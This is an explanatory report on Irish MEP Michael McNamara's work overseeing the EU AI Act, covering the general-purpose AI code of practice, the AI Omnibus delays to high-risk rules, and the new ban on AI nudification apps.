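# Michael McNamara on the EU AI Act's implementation and general-purpose AI rules

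## McNamara's role and the rules he oversees

Michael McNamara is an independent Irish member of the European Parliament who sits with the liberal Renew Europe group. Since October 2024 he has co-chaired the Parliament's working group on the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, which sets duties according to risk and applies in stages. He is a barrister and a farmer. According to *Michael McNamara*, a profile by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, he represented Clare in the Irish parliament from 2011 to 2016 and again from 2020 to 2024, and in 2020 he chaired its special committee on the response to Covid-19. He won a seat in the European Parliament for Ireland South in June 2024 and joined Renew the next month. He had earlier worked at the OSCE, the European security organisation (De Melo Ponce, 2024, *The Renew Europe Group welcomes independent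 MEP Michael McNamara*). He is a full member of the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) and a substitute on the industry committee. In October 2026 he was still speaking on AI in plenary (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

McNamara took no part in negotiating the AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, and the Parliament agreed the text with the Council, which represents the member states' governments, before he took his seat in mid-July 2024. The Act entered into force at the start of August. Kroet, in *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers*, describes his co-chair on the working group, Brando Benifei, an Italian from the centre-left Socialists and Democrats, as one of the Act's two co-rapporteurs, the members who draft the Parliament's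 position and lead its negotiators. The other was Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from Renew. When the co-chairs say that the Commission has strayed from what lawmakers intended, Benifei can therefore cite agreements he negotiated himself, while McNamara has to rely on the text and on what colleagues tell him.

### The working group

The LIBE and Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) committees set up the group, with McNamara representing LIBE as co-chair and Benifei representing IMCO. The Parliament has traditionally had little say in how the Commission applies a law once it is in force, and members who work on technology have been trying to change that. According to CADE's *European Parliament forms joint working group to monitor AI Act implementation*, the two committees were concerned in the summer of 2024 about how openly the Commission was staffing the AI Office, its department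 for supervising general-purpose AI models, and what part civil society would have in putting the Act into effect. They could model the group on those the Parliament already ran for its two big laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *European Parliament Sets Up Working Group to Oversee Implementation* quotes the news service MLex as saying those earlier groups were meant to "maintain pressure on the European Commission".

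Two days before McNamara was appointed co-chair, Bertuzzi (2024) reported for MLex that Sophie Wilmès, a former Belgian prime minister, was the frontrunner. Renew, his political group, then chose McNamara at an internal meeting, according to Bertuzzi (2024), in *Michael McNamara appointed co-chair of European Parliament's AI working group*. The group had the right to fill the post, and McNamara was a first-term member who had not worked on the file before. Birgit Sippel, a German Social Democrat, and Markéta Gregorová of the Czech Pirate Party joined as members, and the Legal Affairs Committee also asked for a place.

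In remarks that the Clare Echo, a local newspaper, printed on his appointment, McNamara described the group's job as making sure "the Commission are doing what was envisaged when the Act was passed". That is a fairly narrow standard, because it covers whether the Commission follows the law as adopted, not whether the law is good. Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) reported that in January 2026 he became one of two rapporteurs on the AI Omnibus, the law that amends the Act. This made the standard harder to apply, since he was now helping to rewrite the text he was checking the Commission against.

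The group works mostly behind closed doors, so its reports to committee are the best public record of its thinking. Kroet (2024) explains in *European Parliament's legal committee seeks involvement in AI group* that such groups follow how a law is working in practice and invite Commission officials and companies to discuss new developments. They also scrutinise delegated acts, the detailed rules that the Commission may adopt by itself where a law allows it. The group first met in Strasbourg on 24 October 2024, and McNamara reported on the meeting to LIBE on 21 November. The European Parliament's page on the group lists ten such reports up to February 2026.

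Stieffatre reports in *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice* that Benifei told IMCO in December 2024 that the group wanted changes to the draft code of practice. Providers of general-purpose models can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. Among other changes, the group wanted providers to have an independent expert assess systemic risks. The following month, Benifei complained that the Commission was late with its guidelines on banned AI practices and was drafting them out of sight. "There is no draft available for the latest version", he told colleagues, as Stieffatre reports in *European Parliament's monitoring groups note lack of transparency and resources*. The guidelines came out in February 2025, the month Benifei had already told members to expect them, so his complaint probably did not speed them up. In both cases Benifei was speaking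 for the group, so his statements are weak evidence of what McNamara himself thought.

The group's meeting of 4 February 2026, for example, had two panels. In the first, people drafting a code of practice on labelling AI-generated content (separate from the code for general-purpose models) presented their progress and exchanged views with members. In the second, Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, gave an overview of the AI Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed the previous November, and discussed it with members. Sioli was in charge of supervising general-purpose models in Europe, and the group's co-chair was about to negotiate over the Commission's proposal. Members could press her on any point, but what they said did not bind her office. A report to committee followed on 25 February.

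The group also gets information from outside the Commission. On 4 March 2026 it heard from Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions' own use of AI. In his speech, *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, Wiewiórowski (2026) told members that his office had mapped potentially high-risk AI across the EU's administration and had found most of it in employment and in security and justice. He also said that the Parliament's help in the budget procedure had allowed him to hire for his new AI unit. Votes on the budget and on legislation give the Parliament stronger leverage than monitoring does, but they belong to the full Parliament and not to a monitoring group.

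The group cannot fine a company, open an investigation or instruct the AI Office. According to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, the Commission alone, through the AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems. The Act also creates three non-parliamentary bodies to help them: a board of member-state representatives, a scientific panel and an advisory forum. The co-chairs have access to officials and a public platform. In July 2025, for instance, they issued a joint statement on the finished code of practice (Agence Europe, *AI Code of Practice*).

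### What providers of general-purpose models must do

The Act treats AI models and AI systems differently. A model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks and go into many products; Marcelin's examples are OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3. For practical purposes, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP).

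All providers of such models have the same basic duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives in full. They must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model and on its evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. They must also give separate documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own products, so that those companies understand its capabilities and limits well enough to meet their own obligations. They need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes identifying and respecting rights holders' notices that reserve their works. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using a template from the AI Office.

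Free and open-source models get a partial exemption. If the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), architecture and usage information are all public, the provider can skip both sets of documentation but still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

In the Act, systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The legal definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread "at scale across the value chain". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the lower threshold, and the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk. The 10²⁵ threshold is under review, according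 to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. It measures the computing used in training, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

Providers above that line must notify the Commission and take on four further duties:

- **Evaluation.** They test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it fail or misbehave.
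- **Risk mitigation.** They assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether those risks come from developing the model, releasing it or using it.
- **Incident reports.** They keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies.
- **Security.** They protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, against cyberattack.

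These risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Article 55 states these duties broadly. It does not specify how much testing is required or how much risk is acceptable, and it requires only an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Harmonised standards, which are technical standards written at the Commission's request, should eventually supply the detail, and the law presumes that a company which meets them complies. Until such a standard exists, a provider may rely on the code of practice to demonstrate compliance. A provider that chooses not to must demonstrate compliance to the Commission by other adequate means. Much of what the Act requires in practice therefore depended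 on who drafted the code and what they put in it.

The duties and the power to enforce them arrived at different times. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give three dates:

| Date | What changes for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin to apply, and new models must comply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties, including with fines |
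| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

For the first year, providers had legal duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. The AI Office used that year to hold what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them, and it still tries these first now that it can impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Providers of older models have two years to make them comply.

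### High-risk systems are a separate matter

These rules cover general-purpose models because of what the models can do, regardless of how people later use them. A separate set of rules covers high-risk systems because people use them for tasks where an error can seriously harm someone's safety or rights, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or assisting in surgery.

One product can involve both a high-risk system and a general-purpose model. A firm that builds recruitment software on a general-purpose model is the provider of a high-risk system, and has to manage risks, keep logs and arrange for human oversight. The company that made the model is responsible for the model.

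The 2026 delays to the AI Act concern high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned.

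McNamara has been involved in three disputes, which span both sides of that line. The first was over whether the code of practice weakened the Act it was supposed to put into practice. The second, over delaying and simplifying the Act, is mostly about high-risk systems. The third is over whether the AI Office and the Act can govern the most advanced models at all. A statement he signs with Benifei is a joint text, and a position the Parliament adopts with him as rapporteur is a compromise between political groups, so readers can't be sure from either what he would have wanted on his own.

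## Whether the code of practice weakened the AI Act

### How the experts wrote the code

The Commission had 13 independent experts draft the code of practice. More than 1,000 stakeholders gave them input, including model providers, small companies, academics, rights holders and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Marcelin and Apraxine report in *The European Union's AI code of practice* (2025), a briefing for members of the Parliament, that the first round drew nearly 1,400 participants.

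The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code of practice. Three drafts failed to satisfy stakeholders, and the fourth and final version came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties it explains began to apply. McNamara remarked in mid-2025 that the code's lateness made a delay logical.

The final code has 40 measures in three chapters. The first two are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the third is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk:

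- **Transparency.** Providers fill in a standard form documenting the model. The AI Office or a national authority can ask for information from it, but has to state its legal basis.
- **Copyright.** Providers promise not to get around paywalls and to keep their web crawlers away from known piracy sites. They also promise to obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers what to leave alone. Rights holders complain that robots.txt gives them too few options, though they have not agreed on a replacement.
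- **Safety and security.** Providers keep a written framework stating how much systemic risk they will accept, when they expect their models to pass the highest risk tiers, and what they will do about it.

The Commission promises signatories a ready-made way to demonstrate compliance, less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

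People fought over the voluntary code because of these advantages. Although the code cannot amend the Act, a signatory is unlikely to do much that the code does not require if the AI Office accepts it as evidence of compliance.

### Too weak, or too heavy

In March 2025 the people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, about the third draft of the code. They complained that assessing and mitigating various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", as Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported at the time. Benifei signed, as did Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council during Spain's presidency, and six current or former members of the Parliament from four political groups.

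Their legal argument starts with how the Act classifies models as having systemic risk, either by their capabilities or by their size and reach. The provider of such a model must assess every systemic risk it poses, and the Act's definition of those risks includes risks to fundamental rights and "society as a whole". The negotiators thought the drafters had confused classifying models with assessing their risks, and so had used the capability test to shorten the list of risks that providers must assess. They also cited case law of the EU's Court of Justice under which only the legislature can adopt a law's essential rules. On that view, a code of practice had no authority to narrow what the Parliament and the Council had agreed, and the negotiators wanted Virkkunen to reject any code that did so.

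The drafters had some basis in the Act, however. It defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and much weaker systems can also discriminate or spread falsehoods. The negotiators could reply that one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law) lists harmful bias and threats to democratic processes as examples of systemic risk. That makes it hard to argue that lawmakers meant addressing these risks to be optional, although recitals only guide interpretation and don't create duties, so the question of how much a provider must do remains open.

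McNamara did not sign the March letter. Everyone who signed had taken part in the negotiations, and he had not, so the lack of his signature is not evidence of whether he agreed.

The final code only partly met the objection. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, it names four systemic risks: loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, the manipulation of human behaviour and opinion, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Early drafts had included fundamental rights in the core definition, but the third draft moved them to what the firm calls an "only if you find it" category, and they did not return to the named list in the final code. Even so, Benifei said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights in the final text, Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

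Industry mainly objected that the code asked for too much. In its statement on the final text, *AI Act* (2025), CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer and communications companies, called the burden on providers disproportionate. It accepted that the safety chapter was now clearer but still found it too prescriptive, citing external evaluations as an example. It thought the copyright chapter had got worse, with complaint procedures, special requirements for search engines and vague plans for new opt-out tools, all of which it considered outside the Act's remit. It also argued that companies that signed would be worse off than those that didn't, and that everyone needed more time because the Commission's guidelines had still not appeared.

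CCIA's objection to external evaluations has merit, because Article 55 requires providers to test their models but does not say that outsiders must take part. McNamara's working group had asked for independent assessment of systemic risks in December 2024, so CCIA was objecting to something the group wanted. CCIA's claim that signing puts a company at a disadvantage is less convincing, since most of the largest providers signed within three weeks. Marcelin and Apraxine also record that other representatives of large technology companies welcomed the changes in the final version.

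The Commission defended the code on practical grounds. Virkkunen said that AI stakeholders had helped to design it, that it was "aligned with their needs", and that signing would give providers a "clear, collaborative route to compliance". Without a code, each provider would have had to work out its own evidence and hope that the AI Office accepted it. A demanding code that nobody signed would have been of little help to the office either. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the board of member-state representatives confirmed that the code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

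Critics took the phrase "aligned with their needs" as an admission. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, had published a report arguing that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. The Parliament's absence from the drafting also bothered people who thought the code was too strict. An article on Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for constitutional lawyers, objected that the experts were adding new requirements to the Act "without input from the European Parliament".

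### What McNamara signed

In his first letter, on 10 April 2025, McNamara joined 30 other members in writing to Virkkunen about companies that could avoid the rules by wrongly describing their models as open source. Birgit Sippel and Markéta Gregorová, both members of the working group, head the list of signatures, and 18 of the 31 signatories were Social Democrats.

The letter, which the Open Source Initiative published as *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), uses Meta's Llama models as its example. Meta forbids the use of Llama to train other AI systems and requires developers whose Llama-based products become very successful to negotiate a special licence. The members also complained that companies were holding back parts of their code and information about their training data. Small firms building on such a model would struggle to check it for bias,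 copyright or data protection problems, so they could not be confident of complying with the Act. The members asked the Commission and the AI Office to make clear that models like these do not count as open source under the Act.

The Act's open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the letter mattered most for the smaller Llama models and similar ones.

By 9 July, the day before the code was published, McNamara had joined Benifei, Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak in putting written questions about it to the Commission. Voss, a German conservative, posted the text on LinkedIn as a letter. McNamara was the only one of the five who had not signed in March. They objected to "the last-minute removal of key areas", such as public transparency, and to weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk, according to *AI Act code of practice draws 'great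 concern' from EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025). They also asked how the Commission could think due process had been respected "if the European Parliament was not consulted", while most providers had reportedly received the full final draft.

There is good evidence for the cuts. On 3 July the experts told participants that they were deleting the public transparency provisions because the Act gave no legal basis for them. The American law firm Paul, Weiss, in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, found that the final code had "stripped back" the detail on what risk assessment frameworks should contain and relied more on general principles. But the published code still commits signatories to publishing summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Either the experts restored some of the provisions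 in the last week or the loss was smaller than the five members feared.

The allegation about early access is harder to check, and the five members qualified it with "reportedly". Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, an opinion article published before the code, also accuses the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access late in the process.

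A week after the questions, on 16 July, McNamara and Benifei issued a joint statement as co-chairs of the working group. It called the code a "compromise that retains core protections", in the words quoted by MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025). The fullest account of the rest is CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025). The two texts compare as follows:

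| | Questions to the Commission, by 9 July | Joint statement, 16 July |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Objects to the removal of public transparency | Sees a balance between industry and civil society |
| Risk | Objects to weaker assessment and mitigation | Sees a similar balance on risk monitoring and fundamental rights |
| Process | Asks why providers reportedly saw the draft and the Parliament was not consulted | Mentions time pressure, lobbying and geopolitics |
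| Request | An explanation from the Commission | All providers should sign the code and apply it in full |

The questions and the statement are logically compatible, since a code can lose provisions and keep its core, and calling it a compromise implies that someone gave something up. But the statement praises the code on the same subjects where the questions had criticised it, and CADE's account of the statement includes no complaint that the Commission had bypassed the Parliament.

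One explanation is that the co-chairs still disliked the cuts but wanted providers to sign the code anyway. The text was final by then, and a provider that stayed out would have followed its own methods, which might not have been any stricter. Benifei made roughly this argument when the code came out, using the cuts as a reason for providers to sign: "Model providers obtained important concessions, so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code."

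The other explanation is that the co-chairs gave up their objection by welcoming the code. On 16 July the Commission and the member states had not yet endorsed it. In March, Benifei and his fellow negotiators had asked Virkkunen to reject a code that narrowed the Act. The co-chairs could have repeated that demand or asked for changes as a condition of endorsement. Instead they told every provider to sign, after which the Commission had little reason to reopen the text for the Parliament.

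The first explanation fits the statement's wording better. The co-chairs asked the Commission and member states to resist any further dilution, and Agence Europe reported that they called the code a "necessary first layer of protection", which implies that more should follow. They also said its value would depend on enforcement by the AI Office, which could not yet impose fines. Still, the second explanation is right about the effect, because after the statement the co-chairs no longer had whatever leverage their objection had given them. McNamara's own view of this is less clear, since he made no remark about concessions comparable to Benifei's.

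### Who signed the code

Some 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. Meta refused, claiming the code restricts innovation. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026. By September there were 21, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a page it updates as signatures come in. Eight small organisations, including Lawise and Virtuo Turing, were no longer listed, and one, AI Studio Delta, had joined. All the large providers stayed, including Anthropic.

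Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta still has not signed, nor have the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu. The call for all providers to sign has succeeded with most of the leading American companies but not with the Chinese ones. Meta did sign the separate code on labelling AI-generated content in 2026, according to the European Commission.

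Signatories now apply the code through a taskforce chaired by the AI Office, and its interpretation is not yet settled. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on just one of the code's commitments, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It interprets the commitment with the methods lawyers use on legislation, including a comparison with related law, and adds a detailed checklist for providers. Some of the detail that the experts left out in July 2025 is therefore returning as guidance, on which the Parliament has no vote.

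## Whether to delay and simplify the AI Act

The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and border control, and a year later for AI built into products that have their own safety laws. McNamara (2026), in *Ireland's digital moment*, wrote that the two European standards bodies needed more time, that member states were not prepared and that industry "could not reasonably comply" without harmonised standards. Few people disputed that the standards were late, but there was disagreement about whether the response should be a short delay, a long one, a rewrite of the Act or no change.

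### The case for a pause and the case for keeping the dates

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked in an open letter for a two-year pause. That September Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, called for a pause on the high-risk rules until the EU better understood their drawbacks. The companies' best argument is that complying before the standards exist can cost more, because a firm must invent its own tests and paperwork and may have to redo them when the standards arrive.

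Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), wanted both to delay the AI Act's rules and to cut them back. She was McNamara's co-rapporteur on the AI Omnibus, leading for the internal market committee while he led for the civil liberties committee. "We have over-regulated Europe," she told the chamber in June 2026, according to Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026). Her case is most persuasive for products. A company that adds AI to a lift or a medical device already has to satisfy a safety law, and adding the AI Act's requirements may cost a lot and add little. In the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, she asked lawmakers not to "punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products". Her argument is weaker for hiring software, which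 has no product safety law of its own.

The Greens and The Left saw no need to reopen the Act and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) warned that simplification could upset the "fragile equilibrium" lawmakers reached in the original negotiations.

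There is also a practical argument for keeping the dates. Harmonised standards make compliance easier to prove, but the Act does not require anyone to use them. Among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems currently need assessment by an outside body, so a firm selling hiring software could have checked its own product against the Act in 2026. Without the standards, it would have been less certain of the result, and in many countries it would have had no authority to ask.

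### What McNamara said about delay

McNamara's earliest remark on the subject dates from February 2025. *EU's AI policy pivot due to overall sense of overregulation* (Mathew, 2025) paraphrases him as saying that the EU acknowledged "a degree of overregulation" and that the Commission generally wanted to simplify the Act. He was describing the mood in Brussels, not necessarily his own view.

McNamara sounded warier of that mood in June 2025, in his Irish Times opinion article *US pressure has complicated efforts to regulate AI*. Poland had just called for a "stop-the-clock" pause on parts of the Act. He took this as a sign that some governments feared moving too fast or provoking a trade dispute, but he neither endorsed nor rejected the pause. He credited the Commission with having had the courage to propose regulation.

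McNamara was more direct at an IAPP retreat in mid-2025. "I think a delay is acceptable," he said, but a long one "deprives (the regulation) of the momentum it needs to work" (Duball, 2025, *Potential EU AI Act pause opens new questions*). He thought companies needed time because they did not yet know what they had to comply with. He was talking mainly about the late code of practice and the duties on general-purpose models, though those duties started on time in the end. The same reasoning was later applied to high-risk systems.

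McNamara became rapporteur on 15 January 2026, according to The Clare Echo's *Work to begin banning AI-enabled nudification*. In a statement that day, which the Irish news site Gript printed at length, he said amendments should "genuinely simplify implementation without weakening the Act's core safeguards" and that urgency could not replace evidence. In July, after the law had been agreed, he wrote that he viewed omnibus files with scepticism because lobbyists can use fast-track laws to erode protections. He wrote that the result is not always simpler and that "sometimes it is just weaker".

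On this record, McNamara accepted delay because companies lacked the means to comply. Unlike Kokalari, he did not argue that the Act required too much of them. His reasoning seems to favour a delay that ends as soon as the standards are ready, but he and Kokalari rejected the Commission's proposal, which was close to that.

### Who decides when the rules start

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties start after it issued a decision confirming that standards and other support were available. The duties would begin six months after the decision for listed uses such as hiring, and twelve months after it for AI in regulated products. If the Commission made no decision, they would begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

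The rapporteurs' draft of February 2026 removed the Commission's power to bring the dates forward (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Leading EU lawmakers push for fixed AI Act deadlines*). The report their committees later adopted, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Kokalari and McNamara, 2026), gave legal certainty and predictability as the reason. The Council agreed to fixed dates, and the final law contains them.

The three versions would have treated two typical systems as follows:

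| | Software that sorts job applications | AI safety component in a medical device |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's proposal | Six months after its decision, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | Twelve months after its decision, or 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Final law | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under the original Act, the firm selling the hiring software would have had to comply by August 2026, with no standard to follow. Under the Commission's proposal, it could not have been sure of its date until about six months beforehand. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 February 2027 that the standards were ready, for example, the duties would have started on 1 August. Under the final law, the firm can plan for 2 December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready.

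The Parliament therefore got a fixed date by accepting the longest delay the Commission had proposed, which is sixteen months for hiring software and a year for the medical device. A fixed date protects against pressure on the Commission to withhold its decision, but under the proposal, withholding it could only have delayed the start to that same date.

The start date also determines which products are exempt. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties start can keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. If the firm launches its software in November 2027 and leaves the design alone, employers could still be buying it in 2029 without the safeguards. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the later start gives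 companies sixteen more months to use it. Frequent updates will bring many software products under the rules, though how many depends on what authorities count as a significant change.

### The product list and the votes

The committees adopted their report on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. On 26 March the full Parliament adopted its mandate by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

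Besides the new dates, the report contained a much bigger change, which would have taken about a dozen product laws, including those on toys, lifts, radio equipment, medical devices and machinery, out of the part of the Act that applies directly. Makers of these products would have followed their own sector's law, which the Commission could have updated to reflect the Act's requirements.

This was probably not McNamara's idea. The rapporteurs' explanatory statement lists the adjustments they introduced, such as those on AI literacy and bias detection, and the product laws are not among them. Their first draft contained only what they could both agree on, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*. Kokalari, however, had publicly called for removing overlaps with sectoral law.

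Disagreement over the product list then held up the trilogue, the negotiations between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* records that negotiators had expected a deal in late April but could not settle the list. The deal they reached early on 7 May moved only machinery. McNamara called this a "safeguarded compromise". The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that give a level of protection consistent with the Act's, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission has written them, nobody can check whether the protection is equivalent.

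The other products stay under the Act, but the Commission may limit their duties where a product's own safety law has matching requirements that protect people at least as well. It must specify those cases by 2 August 2027, and it may not reduce the overall level of protection. Some of the dispute over medical devices and toys will therefore resume next year over the delegated acts.

The Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* shows that 135 of the abstentions came from three groups on the right: 62 from the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), 51 from Patriots for Europe and all 22 from Europe of Sovereign Nations. The Left cast 31 of the 57 votes against.

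The ECR had backed the compromise in an earlier vote "with clear reservations", according to the ECR Group's *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe’s innovators*. By June its members thought the law gave companies too little relief and the Commission too much power. Pisonero Hernández reports that the other two groups also found the simplification too timid, as did McNamara's Renew group, though most of its members voted in favour. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Omnibus*, found that the French members of Renew and the Socialists had largely abstained, as had some members on the right.

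Most of the members who withheld support wanted deeper cuts, while a smaller number did not want the Act reopened. The Greens objected to reopening it but voted 35 to 2 in favour, with nine abstentions. They had welcomed the new ban on nudification apps, which probably made the rest of the package easier to accept.

The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, as Cuatrecasas reported, and took effect three days later, less than a week before the original deadline.

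### Why McNamara pressed for a ban on nudification apps

The Commission's proposal contained no ban on using AI to make sexual images of real people. Around the time of McNamara's appointment, people were making such images with Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's platform X. Duball reports in *Irish MEP McNamara tapped AI Omnibus rapporteur* that X removed the feature after regulators objected. McNamara still wanted to change the law, because the Act's list of prohibited practices did not explicitly mention such images and other companies sold tools that made them. In a speech on 5 May 2026, he described the images as "a systemic gendered harm being industrialised by AI". The Omnibus was the first bill that could add them to the list.

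The ban covers realistic sexual or intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not consented. It works differently for three kinds of actor:

- **The maker of an undressing app.** Its product is meant to create intimate images, so it may sell the app only for use with consent. It should distribute the app in a way that lets it reliably collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent.
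- **The maker of a general image generator.** It breaks the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without significant technical changes, and if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. These might include filters, training the model to refuse, or a way to report abuse.
- **The user.** Under the Act, someone using the system breaks the ban only by setting out to make the prohibited material. Producing it by accident does not count.

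Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must cover the particular generation or manipulation. A person who agrees to pose for a photograph has not consented to someone using AI to undress them in it. Consent is no defence for child sexual abuse material, which the law also bans.

Silvia Semenzin, a researcher on digital violence, argues that the person who makes or shares an image should have to prove consent, so that victims don't have to prove its absence. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) quotes both her and Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority, who said the measure "is not a strict prohibition." Berdaï is right that the ban leaves the underlying technology legal. A total ban would have been hard to reconcile with general image generators, which can produce almost anything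 unless their makers restrict them.

McNamara's own worry in the May speech was the ban's wording. One draft limited the ban to depictions such as "fully exposed" buttocks or breasts, and he warned that an app could escape it by placing a star or a bullseye over someone's genitals. He preferred the British approach, which covered "all or part" of the exposed body parts. The final text drops the word "fully", which meets part of his objection. But it still does not cover partially nude images in which "intimate parts are not revealed", and an app maker could claim that a bullseye keeps those parts from being revealed.

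The ban on AI apps that create sexual images without consent began to apply on 2 December 2026. According to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), the Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines at the same time, and the consultation runs until 8 January 2027. Lawmakers let this rule start before the guidance was final, which they had refused to do for high-risk systems. The difference is defensible because a ban on one kind of output is easier to follow than a full set of technical requirements.

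Enforcement is less certain. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But in June 2026 only eight member states had designated a market surveillance authority, and some of those had no national law giving the authority its powers. Soares also reported that Grok was still generating sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits McNamara with leading the push for the ban. In May, he shared the credit with the Council and groups from across the Parliament.

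### Whether the law passes McNamara's test

McNamara and his colleagues undid several of the Commission's proposed cuts. The Commission had wanted to replace companies' duty to ensure AI literacy among their staff with a call for governments to encourage it. It also wanted to end public registration for systems in a high-risk category that their providers judge not to be high-risk. The final law keeps a literacy duty and the registration, both in lighter form. It lets companies use sensitive personal data to look for bias only where "strictly necessary", which is narrower than the Commission's wording. Providers with AI generators already on the market had to start marking their output by 2 December 2026, two months earlier than the Commission had proposed.

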